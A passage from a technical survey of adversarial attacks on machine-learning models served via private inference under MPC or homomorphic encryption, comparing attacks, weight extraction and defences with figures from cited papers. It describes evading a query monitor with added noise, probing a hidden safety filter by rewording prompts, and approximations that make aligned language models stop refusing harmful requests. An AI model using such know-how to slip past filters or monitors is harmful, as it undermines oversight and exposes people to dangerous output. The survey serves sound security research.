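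DPAttack also worked on commercial image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. With the same limit on the changes, it succeeded 75% to 100% of the time and needed about 20 queries on average.

How developers train a model can matter much more than whether they hide its weights. Liu and colleagues also attacked a network trained on adversarial examples. With up to 1,000 queries, the same version of DPAttack succeeded 48.5% of the time, about half its rate on ResNet-50. It had no access to the weights in either case.

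All these figures count any wrong label as a success. Forcing a particular wrong label usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the attacker sees only labels, according to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025). In that paper, starting one attack from a pattern made on a substitute model cut its average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images needed 12 or fewer.

Substitute models also help when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Xu and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and allowed 10,000 queries per image. Their label-only search succeeded 31% of the time on its own and 79% with gradients from two substitute models.

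#### Revealing only the top label

A protocol can compute the highest-scoring class on the shares and reveal only that class. With 1,000 classes, this takes 999 comparisons, about 8% as many as in the drug-screening model. Hiding the scores rules out score-guided searches, which often makes the attacker's task considerably harder. Chen and colleagues found that their score-guided attack on ResNet-50 did better than a label-guided one given ten times as many queries.

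Still, ordinary services can hide their scores too, and DPAttack needs only labels. Homomorphic encryption may be worse at hiding scores. Xue and colleagues note that in current homomorphic encryption systems, the client decrypts the raw output of the model's last linear layer and so receives all the scores.

### What MPC adds to an ordinary prediction service

An ordinary prediction service also hides its weights from clients, who send inputs and get answers as they would under MPC. If the protocol computes the same function, a black-box attack that works on the ordinary service works just as well on the MPC version.

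The table shows who has the weights in different arrangements, assuming everyone follows the protocol. An outsider is someone who takes no part in the protocol, such as a person who puts stickers on a stop sign.

| Arrangement | Owner or participants | Servers | Client | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction service | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Private inference between a client and the model's owner | Yes | Yes, the owner is the server | No | No |
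| Private inference on outside servers | Yes | No, unless they collude | No | No |
| Private inference with public weights, as in drug screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure training, with the model kept as shares | No | No, unless they collude | No | No |
| Secure training, with the model released to participants | Yes | No, unless they collude | No | No |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

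MPC mainly helps by hiding the weights from attackers on the servers. If a company runs an ordinary model on a cloud provider's computers, an employee of the provider or a hacker could copy the weights and use them for white-box attacks. If the company splits the model between two providers under MPC, someone who breaks into one of them gets only random-looking shares of the weights.

MPC can also hide the weights from clients who would otherwise run the model themselves. Suppose a hospital isn't allowed to send its scans to anyone. Without MPC, the company might install its model on the hospital's own computers, where a dishonest employee could copy the weights. With MPC, that employee can only send queries. But an ordinary prediction service also limits the employee to queries, so MPC hides nothing more if the hospital would otherwise have used one.

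After secure training, participants who receive the finished model can run white-box attacks on it, even though the protocol hid its weights until then. If the model stays secret-shared, even the participants are limited to black-box attacks.

MPC can also slow attackers down because each query takes longer. Huang and colleagues estimated that one BERT-Base prediction with homomorphic encryption would take 149 seconds. At that speed, 500 queries in a row would take about 21 hours and 10,000 would take 17 days. But at 10 milliseconds per query, as in the drug-screening system, 500 queries take 5 seconds. Slow queries also don't stop an attacker who prepares an example on a substitute model and submits it once.

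### Clients that extract the weights

Under some protocols, clients can get the weights. In many MPC systems, the client and the server hold shares of the values that pass from one layer to the next. A client that deviates from the protocol can change its shares during the computation.

Suppose the small classifier is the last layer of a larger network, and for some input the two values that reach it are 1 and 1. An honest client gets a score of 1. A malicious client adds 1 to its share of the first value, so the last layer receives (2, 1) and the score rises to 4. The client learns from the increase that the first weight is 3. It can find the second weight in the same way, and then work backwards through the earlier layers. An ordinary client can't do this because it can choose only the input to the first layer, and it doesn't know how the layers in between will change that input.

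In 2021, Lehmkuhl and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a malicious client reconstructs all of a model's weights by interacting with the protocol. Their attack takes far fewer queries than the best black-box extraction attack, according to *SIMC 2.0* (2022). Another extraction attack, *SEEK* (2022), targets hybrid protocols.

Once the client has the weights, it can make adversarial examples without sending any more queries. A model can therefore be easier to attack under one of these protocols than on an ordinary prediction service, which gives clients no access to the values between layers.

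The attack doesn't contradict the protocols' security proofs, which assume semi-honest parties. But this assumption is less plausible for clients than for the company that runs the service. Xue and colleagues point out that a company that cheated would risk its reputation, whereas a service has many clients with different motives, and only one of them needs to cheat. Most of the systems that Das and colleagues audited still rely on the semi-honest assumption.

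Lehmkuhl and colleagues also designed a protocol called Muse, which protects the weights from malicious clients but still assumes a semi-honest server. According to *SIMC 2.0*, Muse requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, a similar protocol for semi-honest parties. Chandran and colleagues reduced both with a successor called SIMC, which *SIMC 2.0* improves further. Systems that use only homomorphic encryption avoid the problem Muse addresses, because the client never holds any values from the middle of the network.

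A protocol that is secure against malicious clients limits them to black-box access. They can still train a substitute model on the answers they receive, as they could with an ordinary service.

### Queries that the provider cannot inspect

An ordinary provider can look for signs of an attack, because searching for an adversarial example usually involves many almost identical inputs. A defence called Blacklight computes a fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm if it matches recent ones too closely. Liu and colleagues tested it on an ordinary vision transformer with up to 100 queries per image. It detected five earlier label-only attacks every time and a sixth 95% of the time, after an average of 2 to 11 queries depending on the attack.

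Blacklight originally detected DPAttack in more than three-quarters of cases. Liu and colleagues then added random noise to each query so that the fingerprints no longer matched. Blacklight never detected this version, which succeeded on 43% of the images. Monitoring can therefore stop many attacks, but not one designed to evade it.

Private inference with MPC makes it easier for attackers to avoid detection. The provider never sees the inputs, so it can't compute Blacklight's fingerprints, and even attacks that Blacklight would catch after a few queries can continue undetected. If someone later reports an incident, the provider has no readable record of what the client sent.

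The provider can still count each client's queries and limit them. This helps against attacks that need thousands of queries, but DPAttack needs an average of only about 20 on commercial services, which could easily be ordinary use.

The servers could also run the check inside the protocol. They would compute each query's fingerprint on the shares, keep it in shared form, and compare it with those from earlier queries. This would add comparisons, which take a lot of computation and communication under MPC. The parties would also have to decide who learns the result. If an alarm goes to the provider, it reveals something about the client's inputs. If the protocol only refuses to answer, the client learns that it has been caught and can try a different approach.

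Language models raise a similar problem. The provider of an ordinary chatbot can run a filter on each prompt to catch requests for dangerous information or attempts to get around the model's safety training. If the prompts are secret, the filter has to run under MPC too, so the parties must compute something like

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} \text{refusal} & \text{if } c(x) > t,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

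where $c$ is the filter's score for the prompt $x$ and $t$ is the threshold. This adds the cost of the filter to every prompt, including harmless ones. Clients can also probe the filter by rewording a prompt until it gets through, and the provider can't see them doing so.

### "Encrypted models" that do not use MPC

Some researchers use "encrypted model" for a defence that does not use secure computation. They divide each training image into square blocks, scramble every block with a secret key, and train an ordinary model on the scrambled images. When a client submits an image, the service scrambles it with the same key and passes it to the model. The service sees the original image and runs the model in plaintext. This method changes the function the model computes, so the model makes different mistakes, whereas MPC hides the computation and leaves the function unchanged.

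Tanaka and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet18 would fool versions of it trained on scrambled images. They scrambled the images in three ways: shuffling the pixels, inverting some of them, and applying a stronger cipher to the pixel values. With the stronger cipher on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, their most effective attack succeeded only 24% of the time. In the weakest settings, such as shuffling within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, it succeeded more than 99% of the time.

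The best result is less impressive next to the 32% success rate on the vision transformer, which used no key. Just using an unusual model seems to give much of the same protection against transferred adversarial examples.

The key also has to stay secret. Tanaka and colleagues made adversarial examples on a shuffled model, and their success rate was 100% against a target with the same key and 26% against a target with a different key. All the examples were made on a source model, so the results don't show how well the defence works against someone who queries the protected model directly. Such an attacker doesn't need the key, because the service scrambles every image it receives.

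## How fixed-point arithmetic and replaced activation functions change a model's errors

The servers compute only a close approximation of the original model because they round numbers and use simplified activation functions. This approximation gets some inputs wrong that the original gets right, and vice versa. These differences might accidentally stop an adversarial example from working if the attacker prepared it on the original model.

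### Rounding numbers and products

To encode a number with $m$ bits of precision, a party multiplies it by $2^m$ and rounds down to a whole number. Dividing by $2^m$ gives back roughly the original number. The table shows what happens to 0.3.

| Precision | 0.3 × 2<sup>m</sup> | Stored as | Decoded as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4.8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 12 bits | 1,228.8 | 1,228 | 0.2998 | 0.0002 |
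| 16 bits | 19,660.8 | 19,660 | 0.29999 | 0.00001 |

With 12 bits, every positive number below 1/4,096 becomes zero, so a model loses its smallest weights. More bits reduce the rounding error but leave less room for large numbers. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) explains that the modulus must be large enough that no addition or multiplication wraps around. CrypTen, Meta's framework for machine learning under MPC, uses 16 bits by default and a modulus of 2<sup>64</sup>. *CrypTen* (2021), the paper that introduced the framework, warns that wrap-around errors are difficult to debug because no single party can detect them.

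Multiplication doubles the number of fractional bits, so the servers have to remove the extra ones. Paul (2024), in *Attacking ML inference via malicious MPC party*, gives the example of 0.6875 × 1.375, which is exactly 0.9453125. With 4 fractional bits, the factors become the integers 11 and 22, and their product is 242. To get back to 4 fractional bits, the servers divide by 16 and drop the remainder, which leaves 15, or 0.9375.

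The servers hold only shares of 242, and the fastest method is for each to truncate its own share. Suppose server A holds 242 + R and server B holds −R, where R is a random mask. Server A divides 242 + R by 16 and rounds down. Server B does the same with R, then negates the result. If R is 100, they get 21 and −6, which add up to 15. If R is 110, they get 22 and −6, which add up to 16, and that decodes to 1.

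One mask in eight gives 16 and the others give 15. The average is 15.125, which equals 242/16, so this rounding is random but correct on average. A share can also wrap around and make the result completely wrong, but for values below 2<sup>31</sup> and a modulus of 2<sup>64</sup>, this happens at most about once in four billion truncations.

#### What rounding does to the small classifier

The small classifier multiplies each entry by 10 and rounds to the nearest whole number. The input (0.54, 0.76) has a true score of 0.1, a "yes", but its encoding, (5, 8), scores −0.1, a "no". Rounding changes (0.46, 0.74) from a "no" to a "yes", because its true score is −0.1 but its encoding, (5, 7), scores 0.1. Rounding therefore creates mistakes on some inputs and removes them on others.

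Rounding can change the model's prediction only for inputs close to the boundary. It moves each entry by at most 0.05, so it moves the score by at most 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The adversarial example (0.7, 1.3) scores −0.5, so rounding can't raise its score above zero and correct the prediction. With 16 bits, rounding would move the score by less than 0.0001, and an attacker can overcome that by changing the input very slightly more than they would need to without rounding.

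In a deep network, errors from the early layers pass through all the later ones. Pang and colleagues prove that a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ multiplies the size of an error by at most $\|W\|$, and an activation function by at most its steepest slope. An error of 0.0002 that doubled in each of ten layers would grow to about 0.2, which could change more of the model's answers. Some errors disappear instead, because a ReLU removes any error in a value that stays negative. Pang and colleagues argue that errors can't disappear between layers, but their proof covers only linear layers.

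### Approximating the sigmoid

The sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. CrypTen computes it in two steps, using only additions and multiplications. For the exponential, it uses

$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{n}\right)^n,$$

which becomes more accurate as $n$ grows. With $n = 64$, which takes six squarings, the formula gives 7.17 for $e^2$ instead of 7.39.

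For the division, it uses Newton's method, which improves a guess $y_i$ for $1/x$ by computing

$$y_{i+1} = 2y_i - x\,y_i^2.$$

For 1/8, a first guess of 0.1 leads to 0.12, then 0.1248, then 0.1249997. The true value is 0.125.

With these settings, the sigmoid of −2 is computed as about 0.1225 instead of 0.1192, mostly because of error in the exponential. Pang and colleagues found errors above 0.001 for inputs between −5 and 5 with CrypTen's default method. Extra steps would reduce the error, but each step adds computation and communication, and a network may apply the function thousands of times per prediction.

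### Inputs that fool only the secure version

Pang and colleagues built MPCDiff to find inputs on which these errors change the answer. They tested the frameworks CrypTen, TF-Encrypted and PySyft with three small networks. LeNet, which has five layers and sigmoid activations, recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other two had two layers each. One predicted whether credit card customers would miss a payment, and the other predicted whether bank customers would open a term deposit.

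MPCDiff makes small random changes to ordinary test inputs and runs each changed input through both versions of the model. If the labels differ, it records the input. If the labels match but the outputs are further apart than before, it keeps the input and changes it again. The search therefore moves towards inputs that the two versions label differently.

The experiment tested 15,000 changes to images of digits for each of the nine combinations of framework and network, 135,000 in total, and took about ten days. The secure and plain versions gave different labels in 1,055 cases, and the plain version was right in all of them. The changes to the digits were small, averaging about 0.002 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

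The secure versions were nearly as accurate as the plain ones on ordinary test data. Under CrypTen, LeNet's accuracy fell from 98.65% to 97.25%. The two versions labeled only 32 of LeNet's 2,000 starting images differently, so most of the disagreements appeared only after the search had changed the inputs.

They also ran an ordinary black-box attack on LeNet under CrypTen. The attack used 275,700 queries to produce 100 adversarial examples, 57 of which didn't fool the plain model. The secure version therefore makes some mistakes that the plain model doesn't, and an attacker can find them without knowing about the plain model.

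This doesn't show that the secure version is less robust overall. Pang and colleagues didn't attack the plain model with the same number of queries, so there is no figure to compare with the 100. They also didn't report how many adversarial examples made on the plain model fail on the secure one. The 57% may be partly due to attacks usually stopping soon after the label changes. The resulting examples lie just past the secure model's boundary, so even a small difference between the two models' boundaries can mean that the plain model still gives them the original label.

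#### Repairing the approximation

MPCDiff also reduces these errors. It compares each neuron's output in the two versions and ranks the neurons by how often their outputs differ strongly. The developer then uses more accurate approximations for the neurons that differ most often. In CrypTen, this meant raising a setting from 6 to 9, which increases the number of steps in the approximation.

The table shows the results of a first repair, which improved 40 neurons in each network and kept the precision at 12 bits. The last column gives the share of the recorded inputs that the repaired network classified correctly.

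| Network | Framework | Plain accuracy | Accuracy under MPC | Inputs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | CrypTen | 98.65% | 97.25% | 49% |
| | TF-Encrypted | 98.20% | 96.90% | 15% |
| | PySyft | 97.95% | 97.35% | 22% |
| Credit card payments | CrypTen | 82.93% | 80.70% | 87% |
| | TF-Encrypted | 82.93% | 80.10% | 57% |
| | PySyft | 82.93% | 80.70% | 68% |
| Term deposits | CrypTen | 90.00% | 89.90% | 72% |
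| | TF-Encrypted | 90.10% | 90.10% | 89% |
| | PySyft | 90.10% | 89.40% | 97% |

LeNet has thousands of activations, so improving 40 of them helped less. Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by at most half a percentage point.

Pang and colleagues report that repair fixes about half of the recorded inputs and adds 0.02% overhead. They calculated the overhead from the number of additional steps and didn't time the repaired models.

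Changing the precision adds no overhead as long as the modulus stays the same. CrypTen and PySyft handled the recorded inputs best with 15 to 17 bits of precision. Above 18 bits, numbers began to overflow and accuracy on ordinary data collapsed. CrypTen uses 16 bits by default, so some of the errors that Pang and colleagues found at 12 bits would probably not occur in a standard installation.

They then repeated the black-box attack on LeNet with 16 bits and 250 improved neurons. The same number of queries produced 19 adversarial examples instead of 100. Of these, 16 also fooled the plain model, down from 43, and 3 did not. A repaired model behaves almost like the plain one, so the plain model would probably have yielded a similar number of adversarial examples. This suggests that the approximation had made LeNet easier to attack, although one attack on one small network is weak evidence.

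### Polynomials outside their range

Many systems replace activation functions with polynomials. For example, a good quadratic substitute for the ReLU between −3 and 3 is

$$p(x) = \frac{x^2}{6} + \frac{x}{2} + \frac{3}{16}.$$

Within this range, its error is at most 3/16. At −10, however, it gives 11.9 instead of 0, and at −30 it gives 135. The next layer receives this value and may square it again.

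*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) calls this the escaping activation problem. Developers can train the network to keep its values within the range, but this limits what the network can learn.

Designers usually choose the range by running sample data through the network and recording the largest and smallest values. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, searched for inputs that produce values outside it. They worked with homomorphic encryption, where a value that grows too large makes the decrypted output useless.

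A network with ranges based on MNIST digits failed on 5.2% of the digits in USPS, another handwriting dataset, without any attack. When a search for failures could rotate and shift the digits and add faint noise, the rate rose to 12.3%. The largest network tested, a classifier of small colour photos, had no failures on a new set of ordinary photos. With rotations of up to 17° and noise of up to 15/255 per colour value, the search made it fail on 46.7% of them. These failures can stop the service from giving a usable answer, but they don't let an attacker choose the answer.

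Kern and colleagues prevented the failures by calculating ranges that provably hold for every allowed input. The photo classifier's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 75.1%, and the digit classifier's accuracy didn't change.

#### Language models that stop refusing

Transformers seem to work fairly well when polynomials replace their activation functions. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) compared image classifiers and found that transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. But a model can stay accurate and still lose other behaviour its developers trained into it.

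*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests seven kinds of approximation on ten language models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. Some of the approximations are polynomials for private inference, including those used in the MPC systems BOLT and BumbleBee. Others round activations to fewer bits or set small ones to zero, which also speeds up ordinary models.

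Zhang and colleagues gave each model 520 harmful instructions and counted how often it failed to refuse. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activation approximation raised the number of failures from 1 (0.19%) to 360 (69.23%), while the model's usefulness on normal tasks barely changed. This figure is for activation approximation in general, so it may not apply to the polynomials used in MPC. Safety did get worse in all the models they tested.

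Errors in the first few layers did the most damage, while errors in the later layers had almost no effect. In the original models, the activations for harmful prompts cluster together. The approximations moved many of these activations into the region normally occupied by harmless prompts, so the models answered the harmful prompts.

This happened without anyone designing a special input. A provider would not notice the change by testing the original model or by checking the secure version's accuracy on ordinary tasks. Providers are under considerable commercial pressure to use such approximations, because BOLT and BumbleBee run more than 20 times as fast as SIRNN, an earlier protocol without polynomials.

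### A server that hides behind permitted errors

Random truncation can also help a dishonest server. Paul studied MaSTer, a 2024 truncation protocol for three servers, one of which may be malicious. The servers truncate each value in two ways and compare the results. Honest results can differ by 1 in the last place, and the check has to accept that difference, so a cheating server can usually add 1 or −1 undetected. An error of 2 passes at most a quarter of the time, so ten such errors in a row would pass less than once in a million attempts.

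Paul asked whether such tiny errors could make the network treat a clean image like an adversarial one. The network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and layers of 32, 16 and 10 neurons. Each neuron in the first layer adds up 784 products. If the server changes every product by one unit in the same direction, it can move the sum by up to

$$784 \times 2^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the number of bits of precision. This is about 3.06 with 8 bits and 0.012 with 16 bits.

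The attack had these steps:

1. Make an adversarial version of an image by changing each pixel by at most 0.1.
2. Run both versions through the network and record the first layer's outputs.
3. Move the clean image's outputs towards those of the adversarial version, as far as the limit allows.
4. Repeat this for the next two layers.

The attack succeeded if the clean image got the label that an untouched network gives the adversarial version. Paul tested 200 images of each digit. With up to 8 bits, the attack always succeeded, because the largest change it needed in the first layer was below 3. The success rate started to fall at 9 bits and was close to zero from about 15.

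It didn't reach exactly zero, which Paul attributes to library functions that don't keep the precision fixed. Another possible reason is that some adversarial images didn't fool the network in the first place. Both versions then get the same label without any tampering, and the test counts this as a success.

A real attack would be much harder because the server would need to know the outputs of every layer for the client's image, which MPC hides. Paul suggests looking for patterns in the errors that work for many images, but didn't test this. The experiment also simulated the arithmetic on an ordinary computer instead of running MaSTer. Many protocols add up all the products for a neuron before truncating, which would limit the server to one unit per neuron instead of 784.

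CrypTen's default of 16 bits would be precise enough for private inference with this network. Training repeats the arithmetic many more times, so a server has more chances to add errors.

### Why rounding can make a model look robust

Rounding can also mislead people who test a model's robustness. The small classifier encodes both 1.00 and 1.01 as 10, so changing an entry from one to the other doesn't affect its score. The gradient of the rounded function is zero almost everywhere, so if a tester uses it in the fast gradient sign method, the input stays the same. The tester might conclude that the classifier is robust, although (0.7, 1.3) still fools it.

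Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker can get around it by taking larger steps. Raising the first entry from 1.0 to 1.1 raises the score by 0.3, which reveals the correct weight of 3. With 16 bits of precision, even the smallest change to an ordinary digital image, 1/255, is hundreds of times larger than the rounding step.

Another way is to use gradients from the original model. Kern and colleagues did this because searching directly on the polynomial network was numerically unstable. Inside the polynomials' range, the two networks behave almost identically, so inputs designed on the original also worked on the polynomial version. For data that had to be in whole units, they ignored the rounding when computing the gradient, which is a common technique.

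Random truncation causes a different problem for attacks that compare scores. If the true scores of two inputs differ by less than the noise, the wrong input may receive the higher score. An attacker can repeat each query and average the results. With 100 repetitions, the typical random error falls to a tenth, and because truncation is correct on average, the average approaches the score the model would give without random truncation errors. Larger changes to the input also make the score differences easier to detect. Noise that developers add on purpose can be much larger, so averaging it out takes more queries.

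Slow predictions can also make a model look more robust in a test than it is. LeNet took 1.57 seconds per prediction under CrypTen, so 275,700 queries would take about five days. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, each adversarial example took an average of 2,757 queries. A tester who stopped after an hour would have made about 2,300 and might have found no adversarial examples.

Better attacks need far fewer queries. Xue and colleagues usually needed about 100 per image to fool classifiers that had both rounding and polynomial activations. Testers can also avoid the delay by running the rounded and approximated function on an ordinary computer without cryptography. The function makes the same kinds of mistakes there, and testers can attack it with full knowledge of its weights and with gradients from the original model.

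## Defences against adversarial examples in private inference

A provider that can't see its clients' inputs can still choose more robust weights before deployment or add randomness to each prediction.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the simplest defence because all the work happens before any cryptography. The developer makes adversarial examples from the training data, gives them the correct labels and trains the model on them. In the standard version, training looks for weights $w$ that do well even under the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input:

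$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

This kind of training produces an ordinary set of weights, so predictions use no more resources under MPC than before. It can help a lot on ordinary networks, where it roughly halved the success rate of DPAttack, for example.

Whether the gain survives conversion depends on how much the conversion changes the model. Rounding alone does little harm. Before rounding, the small classifier's "yes" at (1, 1) withstands changes of up to 0.2 per entry. Rounding to one decimal place can move the score by up to 0.25, so the answer is certain to stay "yes" under changes of up to $r$ per entry if $5r + 0.25 < 1$, or $r < 0.15$. With 16 bits of precision, the loss of robustness would be negligible.

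Polynomial activations are riskier than ReLUs because an attacker can push values outside the range where the polynomials are accurate. If a developer trains with ReLUs and swaps in polynomials afterwards, the network has not been trained on the resulting errors. It is safer to train the network with the polynomials already in place, then test the converted function by attacking it on an ordinary computer.

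Xue and colleagues tested adversarial training on small networks with polynomial activations, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photos in ten classes. Adversarial examples made up 10% of the training data. Without a defence, their attack forced a chosen wrong label on 94% of the images. After adversarial training, it succeeded on 14%, or on 51% when any wrong label counted as success. Accuracy on clean images was 67.9%, about 6 percentage points lower than with the main defence they propose. They didn't test the same networks before conversion, so the results don't show how much of the benefit of adversarial training the conversion removed.

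Developers can also train for robustness while removing ReLUs, which are slow under MPC. *Linearizing Models for Efficient yet Robust Private Inference* (2024) describes networks with up to 11 times fewer ReLUs. They were up to about 47% more accurate on adversarial images than comparable networks without robust training, and up to 1.5% more accurate on clean images. These figures are best cases, so one network may not achieve all three.

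Adversarial training needs only the training data, so a provider can use it without seeing clients' inputs. *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless lists it among the defences that are unavailable because the provider can't see those inputs. Two of the same researchers included adversarial training in their tests for *RobPI*.

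### PI-Attack

*RobPI*, published in February 2026, is a revised version of the 2022 audit. It renames the attack PI-Attack and the defence RobPI, but the main results for both are unchanged. The new material includes the test of adversarial training and an attack that averages repeated queries. Most of the numbers are therefore about four years old, and the attacks they are compared with date from 2019 and 2020.

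Both papers use homomorphic encryption, but the client's role is much the same under MPC, because in both cases it submits an input and gets the model's output. PI-Attack needs only the scores in that output, so it works on any service that returns them.

The attack converts an image into a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients across the whole picture to fine detail. It then takes these steps:

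1. Take the pattern with the lowest frequency that it hasn't tried yet.
2. Add a little of this pattern to the image and query the model.
3. If the score of the correct class falls, keep the change. Otherwise, try subtracting the pattern.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

An attacker who wants to force a particular label follows that label's score instead. The attack starts with broad patterns because they are more likely to affect the answer. Its step size starts at 1.5 times a base value and gradually falls towards half that value.

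The table shows how often each attack made the model output the wrong label the attacker had chosen, with the average number of queries in brackets. The second dataset contains retinal photos, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Diabetic retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Square (2020) | 71.56% (301.6) | 64.14% (99.1) |
| SimBA-DCT (2019) | 73.98% (302.4) | 51.49% (101.0) |
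| PI-Attack, constant step size | 81.48% (299.4) | 63.28% (102.5) |
| PI-Attack, decreasing step size | 94.22% (201.5) | 76.48% (98.5) |

On CIFAR-10, PI-Attack used a third fewer queries than earlier attacks, and on the retina photos it used about the same number. These results don't plainly support Xue and colleagues' claim that it needs three to eight times fewer. The 2022 audit claimed only 2.5 to 3 times fewer from the same figures. The reduction may be larger if measured by how soon PI-Attack matches the other attacks' final success rates. The average query counts can't settle this, because most are almost exactly the maximum the experiment allowed.

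#### Are private networks harder to attack?

The 2022 audit also compared the robustness of private and ordinary networks. It reports that existing searches needed more queries and succeeded less often on private networks, and that SimBA-DCT's success rate at forcing a chosen label was about 80% lower. That figure can't describe the final result in the table, where SimBA-DCT succeeded on 74% of the images, because the rate on an ordinary network would have to exceed 100%. The comparison may come from an earlier point in the search.

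Even if the difference is real, it doesn't mean private networks have fewer adversarial examples. A search with small steps can stall when the activation functions shrink small changes. PI-Attack, which takes larger steps at first, succeeded on 94% of the images.

### Noise on the output scores

Search attacks compare scores, so a provider can try to disrupt them with random noise. RND, a defence from 2021, adds the noise to the input. A server can do this without knowing the input, because it can add a number directly to a ciphertext or a share.

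But polynomial activations can shrink the noise before it reaches the output. Suppose noise changes a value from 0.1 to 0.15. A ReLU passes on the full difference of 0.05. Squaring gives 0.0225 instead of 0.01, a difference of 0.0125, and squaring again reduces the difference to about 0.0004. This example ignores the weights between the layers, and squaring increases the noise for values above one half. In the networks that Xue, Xu and colleagues tested, the shrinking seems to have outweighed any increase. They report that RND stopped about 32% fewer attacks on a private network than on an ordinary one.

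RobPI therefore adds the noise to the output scores, after the last activation function. Each score gets independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $A$ be the true change in the score between two queries. The difference between the two noise values has variance $2\sigma^2$, and it misleads the attacker if it has the opposite sign to $A$ and is larger. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{misled}) = \frac12 - \frac12\,\text{erf}\left(\frac{|A|}{2\sigma}\right),$$

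where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. (The 2022 audit leaves out the second ½, which would make the probability negative for large changes.) With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| True difference | Chance that noise reverses it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% |

By the same formula, the noise rarely changes the labels that honest clients receive. It changes a label only if it reverses the order of the two highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 usually differ by more than 0.5. The small steps in an attacker's search change the scores by much less, so the noise disrupts the search far more.

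RobPI also has an optional training method called dynamic noise training. In each pass through the data, the developer picks a random noise level of up to 0.25 and trains the network on inputs with that much noise added. This makes the network less sensitive to noise.

The table compares the defences on CIFAR-10. "Blocked" means that PI-Attack failed within its limit of about 300 queries when it had to force a chosen label and 200 when any wrong label would do.

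| Defence | Clean accuracy | Chosen label blocked | Any wrong label blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise (RND) | 72.86% | 39.22% | 2.03% |
| Input noise, also in training | 73.71% | 56.33% | 10.39% |
| Adversarial training | 67.88% | 86.20% | 49.08% |
| Output noise | 74.10% | 88.04% | 56.17% |
| Output and input noise | 73.53% | 83.28% | 49.69% |
| Output noise with dynamic noise training | 74.55% | 91.88% | 63.36% |

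The 91.88% is the share of attacks that failed, although the abstract of *RobPI* describes it as a reduction in the attack's success rate. More than a third of attacks still succeeded when the attacker needed only to cause any wrong label. On the retina photos, the best version of RobPI blocked 88.67% of attempts to force a chosen label and 66.41% of attempts to cause any wrong label. Output noise without dynamic noise training blocked 74.14% of attempts to force a chosen label, fewer than the 79.05% blocked by adversarial training.

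Adding noise to the output takes almost no computation. Under MPC with semi-honest servers, one server can add the noise to its share of the score. In the small classifier, server B could have returned 11 rather than 10, and the client would have read 1.1 instead of 1. A maliciously secure protocol would treat this as tampering, so the servers would have to generate the noise inside the protocol as shared random values.

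#### Larger budgets and averaging

An attacker's search can succeed even if some of its steps go the wrong way. If 36% do and every step has the same effect, 100 steps make as much progress as 28 correct ones, so the attacker needs about 3.6 times as many steps. This estimate is simplified, but it shows why a test with a few hundred queries may overstate the protection. Xue and colleagues also claim that RobPI increases the number of queries an attacker needs more than tenfold, but success rates measured at a fixed number of queries can't show this.

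The attacker can average out the noise by repeating each query, as with random truncation. For a true change of 0.05, averaging four repetitions halves the typical noise and reduces the chance of a wrong step from 36% to 24%. With 100 repetitions, the chance falls to 0.02%.

Xue and colleagues tested averaging with the total number of queries fixed, so more repetitions left fewer steps for the search. The table shows how often the best version of RobPI blocked the attack on CIFAR-10.

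| Repetitions of each query | Chosen label blocked | Any wrong label blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.88% | 63.36% |
| 2 | 86.99% | 62.19% |
| 3 | 83.52% | 59.08% |
| 4 | 87.31% | 54.76% |
| 5 | 91.98% | 61.93% |

With five repetitions, the attacker could test only about 60 changes when forcing a chosen label, so the recovery in the last row comes from the limited query budget. An attacker with thousands of queries could repeat each one many times and still test hundreds of changes.

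The paper proposes two remedies. The first, noise with an average of 3 instead of zero, raised the share of blocked attacks from 83.52% to 90.74% when the attacker wanted a chosen label and from 54.76% to 64.19% when the attacker wanted any wrong label. The formula does not explain this improvement, because the average cancels out when the attacker subtracts one query's score from another's. The second remedy, noise in the second-to-last layer, raised the rates to only 85.77% and 59.92% and reduced accuracy on clean inputs to 70.83%.

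#### Examples that need no search

Output noise doesn't help much against an attacker who already has an adversarial example, because noise weak enough to preserve the model's confident correct answers also leaves its confident mistakes unchanged. In the small classifier, (0.7, 1.3) scores −0.5, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the noise would have to be more than five times its typical size to turn this back into a "yes".

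Xue and colleagues didn't test transfer attacks or white-box attacks. Adversarial training may work better than output noise against both, because it changes which inputs fool the model. They also used small networks, with three convolution blocks and two further layers. These networks were about 74% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, while good ordinary networks exceed 95%, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

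### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the server makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, no small change to the original input can alter the result.

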